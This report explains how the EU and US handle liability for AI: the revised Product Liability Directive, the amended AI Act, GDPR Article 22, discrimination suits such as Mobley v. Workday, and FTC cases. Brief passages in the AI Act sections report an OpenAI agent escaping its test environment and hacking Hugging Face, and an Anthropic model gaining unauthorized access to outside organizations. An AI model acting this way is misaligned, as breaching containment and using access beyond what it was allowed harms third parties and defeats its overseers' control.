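The 1985 directive had lasted almost four decades with one significant extension, to raw farm products in 1999. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), Germany's version dates from 1989 and has had no fundamental revision since. The directive's general wording kept it in force, but it was becoming outdated. It defined products as movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software qualified, so it was unclear whether the directive covered AI.

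The new directive's definition of "product" now includes software, digital design files and raw materials, according to Buse's *What Will Change with the New EU Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. AI systems count as software, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Covington explains that manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise while a product is still under their control, such as those caused by a failure to supply a security update.

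The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help:

- A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaches a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
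- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Suppose an AI app recommends an insulin dose and a user is hospitalized after taking it. Once she presents facts that make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose its test records. If the records are too complex for her expert to find the error, she can still win by showing that the app was probably defective and probably caused her injury, unless the developer proves otherwise.

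Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data. The directive also abolishes the €500 threshold for property damage and the caps on liability for personal injury, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the directive would not shift those losses to the bank.

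It is less clear whether product liability covers harmful advice. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed a dangerous health tip. The new directive also distinguishes information from software, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is a defect in the program or wrong information. American courts face similar questions in product liability suits over chatbots.

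### A general law that needs 27 national laws

Each member state must write the Product Liability Directive into national law, a step called transposition, by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposition. Twelve other states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

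Late transposition matters because a victim generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until national law changes, courts apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can. France transposed the 1985 directive in 1998, ten years late. Products marketed before the starting date stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can bring them under the new ones.

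The national laws will differ too. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but states may drop this defense. Finland plans to drop it, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it. The defense could matter for AI because a developer may argue that nobody could have predicted how its model would behave. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Sweden and Finland have also removed the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty, which may make the presumptions easier to use.

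The directive limits these differences by barring states from adopting weaker or stronger rules, except where it permits them. A government that wants to undo the main duties therefore has to persuade the Commission, Parliament and the other governments to change the directive.

### Why one proposal passed

| | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Harm involving an AI system | Harm from any defective product, including software |
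| Proof of fault | Required, with easier proof of its effect | Not required |
| Possible defendants | Developers and users of AI | Manufacturers, importers and, in some cases, sellers and platforms |
| Possible claimants | People and companies | People |
| Discrimination or financial loss | Covered if national law allows such claims | Not covered on its own |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in October 2025 | In force since December 2024 |

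The product liability revision was easier because governments mainly had to update an existing EU law, whereas the AI proposal would have changed how national courts handle fault, an area where legal traditions differ widely.

Timing also helped the product liability revision, which the EU adopted in October 2024, before the Commission made simplifying regulation a priority for 2025. The AI liability proposal was still pending then because work on it had waited for the AI Act. The delay was partly due to the proposal being AI-specific, since a general liability law wouldn't have needed the AI Act's definitions.

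The success of the product liability revision also hurt the AI proposal, because once product liability law covered software, opponents could argue that a separate AI law was redundant. If the revision had failed, the AI proposal might have found more support.

With only one pair of proposals, it is impossible to tell how much each factor mattered. Besides naming AI, the AI liability proposal was new and relied on fault, while the product liability proposal updated an existing law and did not require fault. The AI proposal also never became law, so the comparison is about which rules get enacted, not how long they last afterward. The new product liability rules are still too new to show how long they will last.

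In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have used the new product liability rules even if they had already applied, because only individuals can claim under them and a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it has not put on the market. The company would have to rely on national fault-based law, which the withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to make easier to use.

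*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who had led Parliament's work on the amendment that postponed a central part of the AI Act, replied that the act already provides a full rulebook.

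### The AI Act, duty by duty

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over three years. The Commission proposed an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Duty | Original start | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
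| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | None |
| Staff knowledge of AI | February 2, 2025 | Weaker duty |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | No delay |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | No delay |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
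| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | New duty from December 2, 2026 |

The high-risk duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes their postponement to delays in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance. Companies would otherwise have had to meet requirements without knowing in detail how regulators would judge them.

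The amendment also narrowed some duties permanently. AI in a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only assists users or improves performance does not qualify, so fewer systems will face the high-risk duties even after 2028.

The EU weakened a rule that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A company that offers a short course might satisfy the new wording even if its employees learn little.

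Postponing the high-risk duties may also weaken the product liability law for a time. A court can presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would probably qualify. For AI in medical devices, victims can't rely on those requirements until August 2028, though they can still rely on older device safety rules. General liability therefore depends partly on AI-specific rules staying in place.

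### Why some duties survived

All the original duties in the AI Act name AI, have the same legal form and date from the same day, so none of those features can explain why the EU postponed some and kept others.

The high-risk duties were easier to postpone partly because they had not started when the Commission proposed the amendment, whereas the bans and the duties on general-purpose models already applied. Colorado likewise postponed its AI Act before it took effect. The high-risk duties also affected far more businesses, including employers, banks and makers of machinery, than the duties on general-purpose models did, and they relied more on the unfinished standards.

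The postponement was also part of a wider retreat from regulation. In April 2025 the EU delayed rules that require companies to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights abuses. Like the AI rules, these were recent, expensive for many businesses and not yet fully in effect.

The ban on nudification apps moved in the opposite direction. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system designed for this purpose. A provider also violates the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Users violate the ban only if they set out to make such material.

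Before the AI-specific ban, the Commission had used a general law against the problem, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms whether or not AI made the content. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under that law into X, Elon Musk's social network, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. The Digital Services Act doesn't cover a standalone app that is not a platform, so the AI-specific ban covers additional conduct. The ban may also be harder to repeal than a paperwork requirement, because the victims of the conduct it prohibits are easy to identify and its benefits are easy to understand.

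### Enforcing the duties on general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document how the models work, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

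These duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

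The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training data summary. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

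Further requests concerned specific incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

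The incidents may fall outside the act because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. The Commission could argue that a provider must manage a model's systemic risks throughout its life, but that argument is weaker for a model the provider has never released. Virkkunen maintains that the act is adequate for autonomous agents.

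The AI Office has spent four months asking questions and has not yet announced a fine. Even that is more enforcement than many AI-specific rules have ever received. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, said that Voss has criticized the enforcement as too weak.

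### Article 22 and automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, is Europe's longest-lasting AI-specific rule. It grew out of a 1995 rule and, before that, a French statute of 1978. It may have lasted partly because it depends on whether a human makes the decision, whatever software is used, so it applied to machine learning without amendment.

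For most of that time, Article 22 of the GDPR had little visible effect. Companies could argue that a human made the final decision, even if that person usually followed the computer's recommendation. The Court of Justice first interpreted the article in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

That case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score worked.

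The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects to the decision. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The reasoning extends beyond credit, so if an employer almost always rejects applicants whom a vendor's software scores below 40, the vendor may be making the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. A related GDPR provision entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held in February 2025 that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The company that made the assessment must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand, which it might do by showing how different data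 would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Individuals brought both cases, and both rulings made an old rule stricter without changing its text. The rulings matter more because the AI Act's duties on hiring and credit software have been postponed until December 2027.

The Commission proposed rewriting the article in a second Digital Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025 on the same day as the one on the AI Act. The new text would state when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three permitted grounds would stay the same, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with enough staff to review loan applications could find it easier to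 justify leaving the decision to software. People would keep the right to contest the result and to have a human intervene. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to the change.

Britain, which kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, has already gone further. A 2025 statute replaced Article 22 and now generally allows fully automated decisions with safeguards. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

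## Discrimination law applied to automated decisions

No U.S. federal statute gives people a general right, like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, to contest decisions that software makes about them. An applicant rejected by software usually has to rely on discrimination law. Since 2024, a federal court has applied that law to a company that sells screening software, and other companies have paid to settle similar claims. Over the same period, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, the part of discrimination law best suited to claims about software.

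### A disparate impact claim, step by step

Suppose a hospital chain uses a program to score 2,000 applicants for billing jobs and interviews only those who score above 70. Of 1,200 white applicants, 480 pass, a selection rate of 40 percent. Of 800 Black applicants, 200 pass, a rate of 25 percent. The lower rate is 62.5 percent of the higher one, well under the 80 percent threshold in the EEOC's four-fifths rule of thumb. To meet that threshold, the program would have had to pass 56 more Black applicants.

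The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. One standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce, and courts often treat a gap of more than about two standard errors as significant. Here the gap of 15 percentage points is about 6.9 standard errors. If the chain had passed 12 of only 30 white applicants and 5 of only 20 Black applicants, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors. A small employer can therefore fail the four-fifths comparison by chance.

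The plaintiff also has to identify the practice that causes the gap. Suppose the program deducts points for long breaks in employment. The plaintiff's expert scores everyone again without the deduction, and the Black applicants' rate rises to 36 percent while the white applicants' rate stays at 40. The ratio is now 90 percent, which is good evidence that the deduction caused most of the disparity. If nobody can separate the parts of a selection process in this way, a provision Congress added to Title VII in 1991 lets the plaintiff challenge the process as a whole. That provision could matter a great deal for machine learning models that even their developers cannot separate into parts.

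The chain can still win by justifying the deduction, perhaps with a study showing that people with long breaks make more billing errors. The plaintiff can answer that a skills test would predict errors equally well and produce a smaller gap, and that the chain refused to use it. Employers have an easier defense against age claims, because they only have to show they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

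### The software vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Federal job discrimination law mainly restricts employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither.

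On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it found candidates for employers. But Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the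 employer would have made the decision itself.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable.

She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them. He may try to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent. For now, the whole case depends on disparate impact.

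The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. The brief cited guidance that the EEOC later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The deletion did not undermine the ruling, which relied on the wording of the statutes and on appeals court decisions going back to the 1980s. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that the agency theory is more durable than any guidance because "agent" is an old common-law term. The Supreme Court told judges in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) to give such terms their common-law meaning when a statute does not define them.

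Common-law agency requires that the principal be able to control the agent. This requirement fits AI awkwardly because an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Chang answers that a right of control is enough even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Workday argues in its defense that customers configure the software and make the decisions. This weakens the claim that customers delegated hiring to Workday, but it is also evidence of their control.

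The difficult cases are those in which software makes a recommendation and a recruiter decides. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in the SCHUFA case, but no US appeals court has yet ruled on Lin's reasoning.

### A nationwide age collective

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley pursue his age claim on behalf of others (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The collective action is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. They must opt in to join.

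Members of a collective must be "similarly situated", and Workday objected that these members differed in their qualifications, the jobs they wanted and how employers used the software. Lin found that they shared one common question, whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday also suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

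The order's only direct consequence was that potential members would receive notice and could join. At this stage a judge asks roughly whether the allegations are plausible, and examines the question more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Seyfarth, which represents employers, points out that Lin gave Mobley's claims about the products more weight than Workday's evidence. In July 2025 she extended the order to two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024, and rejected the argument that they were a separate product.

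### Whether the age statute protects applicants

The collective action depends on a disputed reading of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that the act allows disparate impact claims, but the plaintiffs in that case already worked for the employer they sued. The relevant paragraph bars an employer from trying to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities, or otherwise harm that person's "status as an employee", because of that person's age.

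Two federal appeals courts have held that this paragraph of the age statute does not protect job applicants. The Eleventh Circuit (Florida, Georgia and Alabama) ruled in 2016 and the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) in 2019. They reasoned that a person without a job has no "status as an employee" to harm. The preceding paragraph mentions refusing to hire, which suggests that Congress left hiring out of this one deliberately. In 1972 Congress added applicants to the matching paragraph of Title VII but did not do the same in the age statute.

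AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, argued the opposite in a brief supporting Mobley. It said that Congress wrote "any individual" where it could have written "employee", and that the narrow reading gives the broader term no additional meaning. The brief also relies on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact under Title VII. *Griggs* interpreted Title VII's wording before the 1972 change, when it was identical to the age statute's, and AARP reads the decision as protecting applicants too. The textual arguments are fairly evenly matched, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has not decided the question.

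The federal court in Mobley's district had sided with applicants in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017). In January 2026, Workday argued that the *Rabin* court had deferred to the EEOC, and that the ruling was no longer good law after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024). *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, which for 40 years had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves.

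Lin ruled against Workday on March 6, 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she found that *Rabin* had not depended on deference. She added that *Loper Bright* still lets judges weigh an agency's view by the strength of its reasoning, as under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). She found the EEOC's longstanding view that the statute covers applicants persuasive, and rejected an argument based on failed attempts in Congress to mention applicants explicitly. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the ruling unremarkable because courts had allowed such claims for years.

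*Loper Bright* may even make old duties harder for a hostile agency to remove. Under *Skidmore*, courts weigh an agency's view partly by its consistency, so a sudden reversal by the EEOC would carry less weight than its decades-old position. Seyfarth notes, however, that *Loper Bright* did little to disturb powers that Congress expressly gives an agency, and the EEOC has such a power under the age statute. If it used that power to write a regulation excluding applicants, a court might give the regulation more weight than a deleted web page.

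Workday then asked for permission to appeal before the case ended. Lin refused in early July 2026, because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The age question could therefore stay open until the case ends, and a settlement would leave it open longer. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with the other two appeals courts, the collective's federal age claim would fail, but the race, sex and disability claims would remain.

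### California law and the problem of proof

A ruling on June 22, 2026 gave the plaintiffs a possible substitute for the federal age claim. They had added race, sex and age claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them lived outside the state. Lin dismissed those claims in March because the complaint did not tie them to California. The amended complaint alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and this time she let the claims proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Relying on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, she held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if no employer is liable. If other courts agree, California's law could protect applicants across the country whenever the vendor runs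 its software from the state.

Lin also allowed one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, to argue that software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. She threw out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

These rulings concerned what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and none found that Workday's software discriminates. Proving discrimination has been difficult. On June 1, 2026, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that tests its tools through its lawyers can therefore keep the results from the people who most need them. An AI-specific audit rule can require companies to publish such tests, but the general duty not to discriminate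 does not.

Private enforcement also depends on the plaintiffs' lawyers. In a January 14, 2026 order, Lin (2026) criticized "troubling delays" and questioned whether Mobley's lawyers intended to spend what the case required.

In November 2026 Workday cited gaps in the evidence to argue against both the age collective and broader classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny, it told the court there was no evidence that its AI features had scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data contained no ages, and had given no opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can calculate the selection rates that a disparate impact claim normally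 starts from. These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Workday's point that hiring has to be judged job by job has some statistical merit. Suppose one employer passes half of its 1,000 applicants and another passes a tenth of its 1,000, and neither treats older people differently. If 100 of the first employer's applicants and 900 of the second's are over 40, the combined pass rates are 14 percent for older applicants and 46 percent for younger ones. The older group's rate is about 30 percent of the younger group's only because more older people applied to the selective employer, yet the combined figures would suggest discrimination. A sound study would compare people who applied for the same job and then combine the results, which is possible even with thousands of jobs if the data are good enough.

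### Cases that ended in payment or changed practice

Mobley has yet to win money or a change in the software, but plaintiffs in a housing case have won both. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was turned down for an apartment in 2021 because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She had a housing voucher, which means a public agency pays much of the rent. She and other plaintiffs sued in 2022, alleging that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters by relying on credit history and ignoring the voucher. SafeRent, like Workday, argued that its customers made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let claims under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law proceed.

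In November 2024, the judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, split roughly evenly between the renters and their lawyers. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it may not score applicants who use vouchers unless an outside organization has validated the score. That restriction matters more than the money. It lasts until 2029, after the current presidential term ends, and no federal agency can waive it because private plaintiffs obtained it.

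Federal agencies also won settlements before 2025. In 2022 Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, to settle Justice Department charges that its advertising system used protected traits to decide who saw housing ads. The payment was small for Meta, but the company also gave up a tool for finding audiences. It built a new system to reduce differences by race and sex between the people an advertiser targeted and those who saw the ad. A court could oversee the changes until June 2026.

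In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit. Its application software had automatically rejected more than 200 people who were women aged 55 or older or men aged 60 or older. An applicant discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates. A fixed age limit is intentional discrimination, so the EEOC could still bring that case today. A case against a machine learning model that was not designed to consider age would be much harder.

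### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025, announcing a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible. The order lowered the priority of enforcing such liability, expressly including under Title VII. It also called for a review of pending investigations and lawsuits, existing court settlements, and regulations that impose it.

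The order's main argument is that disparate impact treats unequal results as evidence of wrongdoing and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, which would itself be discrimination. Employers do face this pressure, because they can avoid suspicion by equalizing their results across races. But since 1991, Title VII has banned them from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race. The hospital chain could stop deducting points for employment breaks, but it could not add five points to every Black applicant's score.

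The EEOC planned to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025. The people who had filed them could still sue, but Title VII gives them only 90 days after they receive notice. They also lost an investigator who could demand an employer's records at no cost to them. A private plaintiff generally gets such records only after filing a suit that survives a motion to dismiss. Mobley took 17 months to get that far, even though he could point to more than 100 rejections. A later administration could resume enforcement, but it could not help most of the people whose deadlines had passed.

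Credit law has lost a legal test as well as enforcement. In April 2026, the CFPB amended the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to remove the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The test had been in place since 1977, through eight earlier presidencies, so its removal is strong evidence that old general duties are not safe from agencies.

Opponents have sued to overturn the rule, and *Loper Bright* could help either side. The court will decide whether the statute bans unintentional discrimination without deferring to the 1977 regulation or the 2026 one. The CFPB can point out that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits and does not mention effects. Its opponents can cite congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed the approach in *Griggs*, as well as almost half a century of consistent regulation.

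Even if the challengers win, lenders may escape liability for what they do in the meantime. The statute protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. If a lender stops checking whether its model turns down Black applicants for car loans more often than other applicants, and a court restores the effects test in 2028, the lender could argue that it owes nothing for the two years in between. This defense would help mortgage lenders less, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

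### What an agency can undo

Whether a disparate impact rule survives an unfriendly administration depends on where the rule comes from.

| Law | Source of the disparate impact rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | Statute, since 1991 | In force; private plaintiffs can sue |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (jobs) | Statute, since 1990 | In force; private plaintiffs can sue |
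| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Supreme Court ruling, 2005 | In force for employees; disputed for applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 | In force; private plaintiffs can sue |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB regulation, since 1977 | Removed in April 2026; under challenge |
| Title VI (federally funded programs) | Agency regulations | Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025 |

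All six laws are general and decades old. The rules that agencies wrote are no longer in force, while those in statutes or Supreme Court rulings remain. Within this group, legal form explains the outcome better than age or generality does.

A duty that rests on regulations alone can disappear completely, as one did under Title VI. The Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in *Sandoval* had already barred private suits to enforce Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so when the Justice Department repealed its version, which applied to programs it funds, nobody was left to enforce that rule. Title VI still prohibits intentional discrimination by a police department that buys predictive software with Justice Department money, but it no longer subjects the department's program to a federal disparate impact standard. Chang stresses that the repeal does not affect Title VII.

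An agency can weaken even a statutory rule in minor ways. The four-fifths comparison comes from the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, and if the agency drops it, employers will lose a familiar benchmark. The underlying duty would remain, and experts could still test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The Workday suit illustrates the limits of presidential power. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* notes that Lin certified the age collective only a month after the executive order told agencies to abandon the theory behind it.

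Courts pose the more serious threat to Title VII. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Scalia wrote that the Supreme Court would someday have to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A ruling that it is not could strike down both the 1991 provision and similar state laws, at least for race. Without such a ruling, only Congress can repeal the provision.

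Federal agencies cannot override state law unless federal law preempts it. California's 2025 employment regulations define an agent as anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by an employer, including through an automated system. Chang notes that this definition closely follows Lin's 2024 reasoning, so the state's version of vendor liability would survive if the Ninth Circuit rejected hers. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its duty of care for AI but kept its general discrimination law.

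State officials have also used disparate impact since Executive Order 14281. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims, including that its automated lending model had unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. It also agreed to test its models and report to the state attorney general. The order told the US attorney general to examine whether federal law preempts state disparate impact rules, but Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The administration would probably need a new statute or a constitutional ruling to remove the state rules.

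## Consumer protection law applied to AI companies

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still brings AI cases under consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. In 2024 the FTC invoked this ban against a company whose software could write fake reviews. It withdrew the case in 2025, and in 2026 it proposed using the same ban against state AI laws. State attorneys general enforce similar state statutes, and nine of them have sued OpenAI since June 2026.

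### The test for deception

A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53 percent. The advertised figure is a representation likely to mislead, because a teacher who believed it would expect about 2 wrong results in 100 essays, while at 53 percent accuracy the tool would get 47 wrong. The claim is also material, because accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector. Workado settled in 2025 and agreed not to make accuracy claims without evidence.

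The test comes from a 1983 FTC policy statement, a form of guidance that a later commission could have withdrawn quickly. But the FTC applied the test in its own decisions from 1984, courts adopted it, and it has lasted 43 years. Guidance can evidently become durable once courts rely on it.

### One statute under two administrations

In September 2024 the FTC, then under a Democratic majority, announced five AI cases together as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned businesses that promised customers large earnings from online stores, supposedly with the help of AI. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The fifth was against Rytr, a writing assistant.

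The FTC continued most of this work after January 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, became chair. The table lists Rytr and five other cases, which three advocacy groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026) cite as proper uses of Section 5.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Claims about AI weapons screening | Court order, November 2024 |
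| IntelliVision | Claims about facial recognition | FTC order, January 2025 |
| DoNotPay | Claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer | FTC order, January 2025 |
| Workado | Claimed accuracy of an AI detector | FTC order, August 2025 |
| Air AI | Promised earnings from a conversational AI product | Lawsuit, August 2025 |
| Rytr | A tool that could write fake reviews | FTC order, December 2024; set aside December 2025 |

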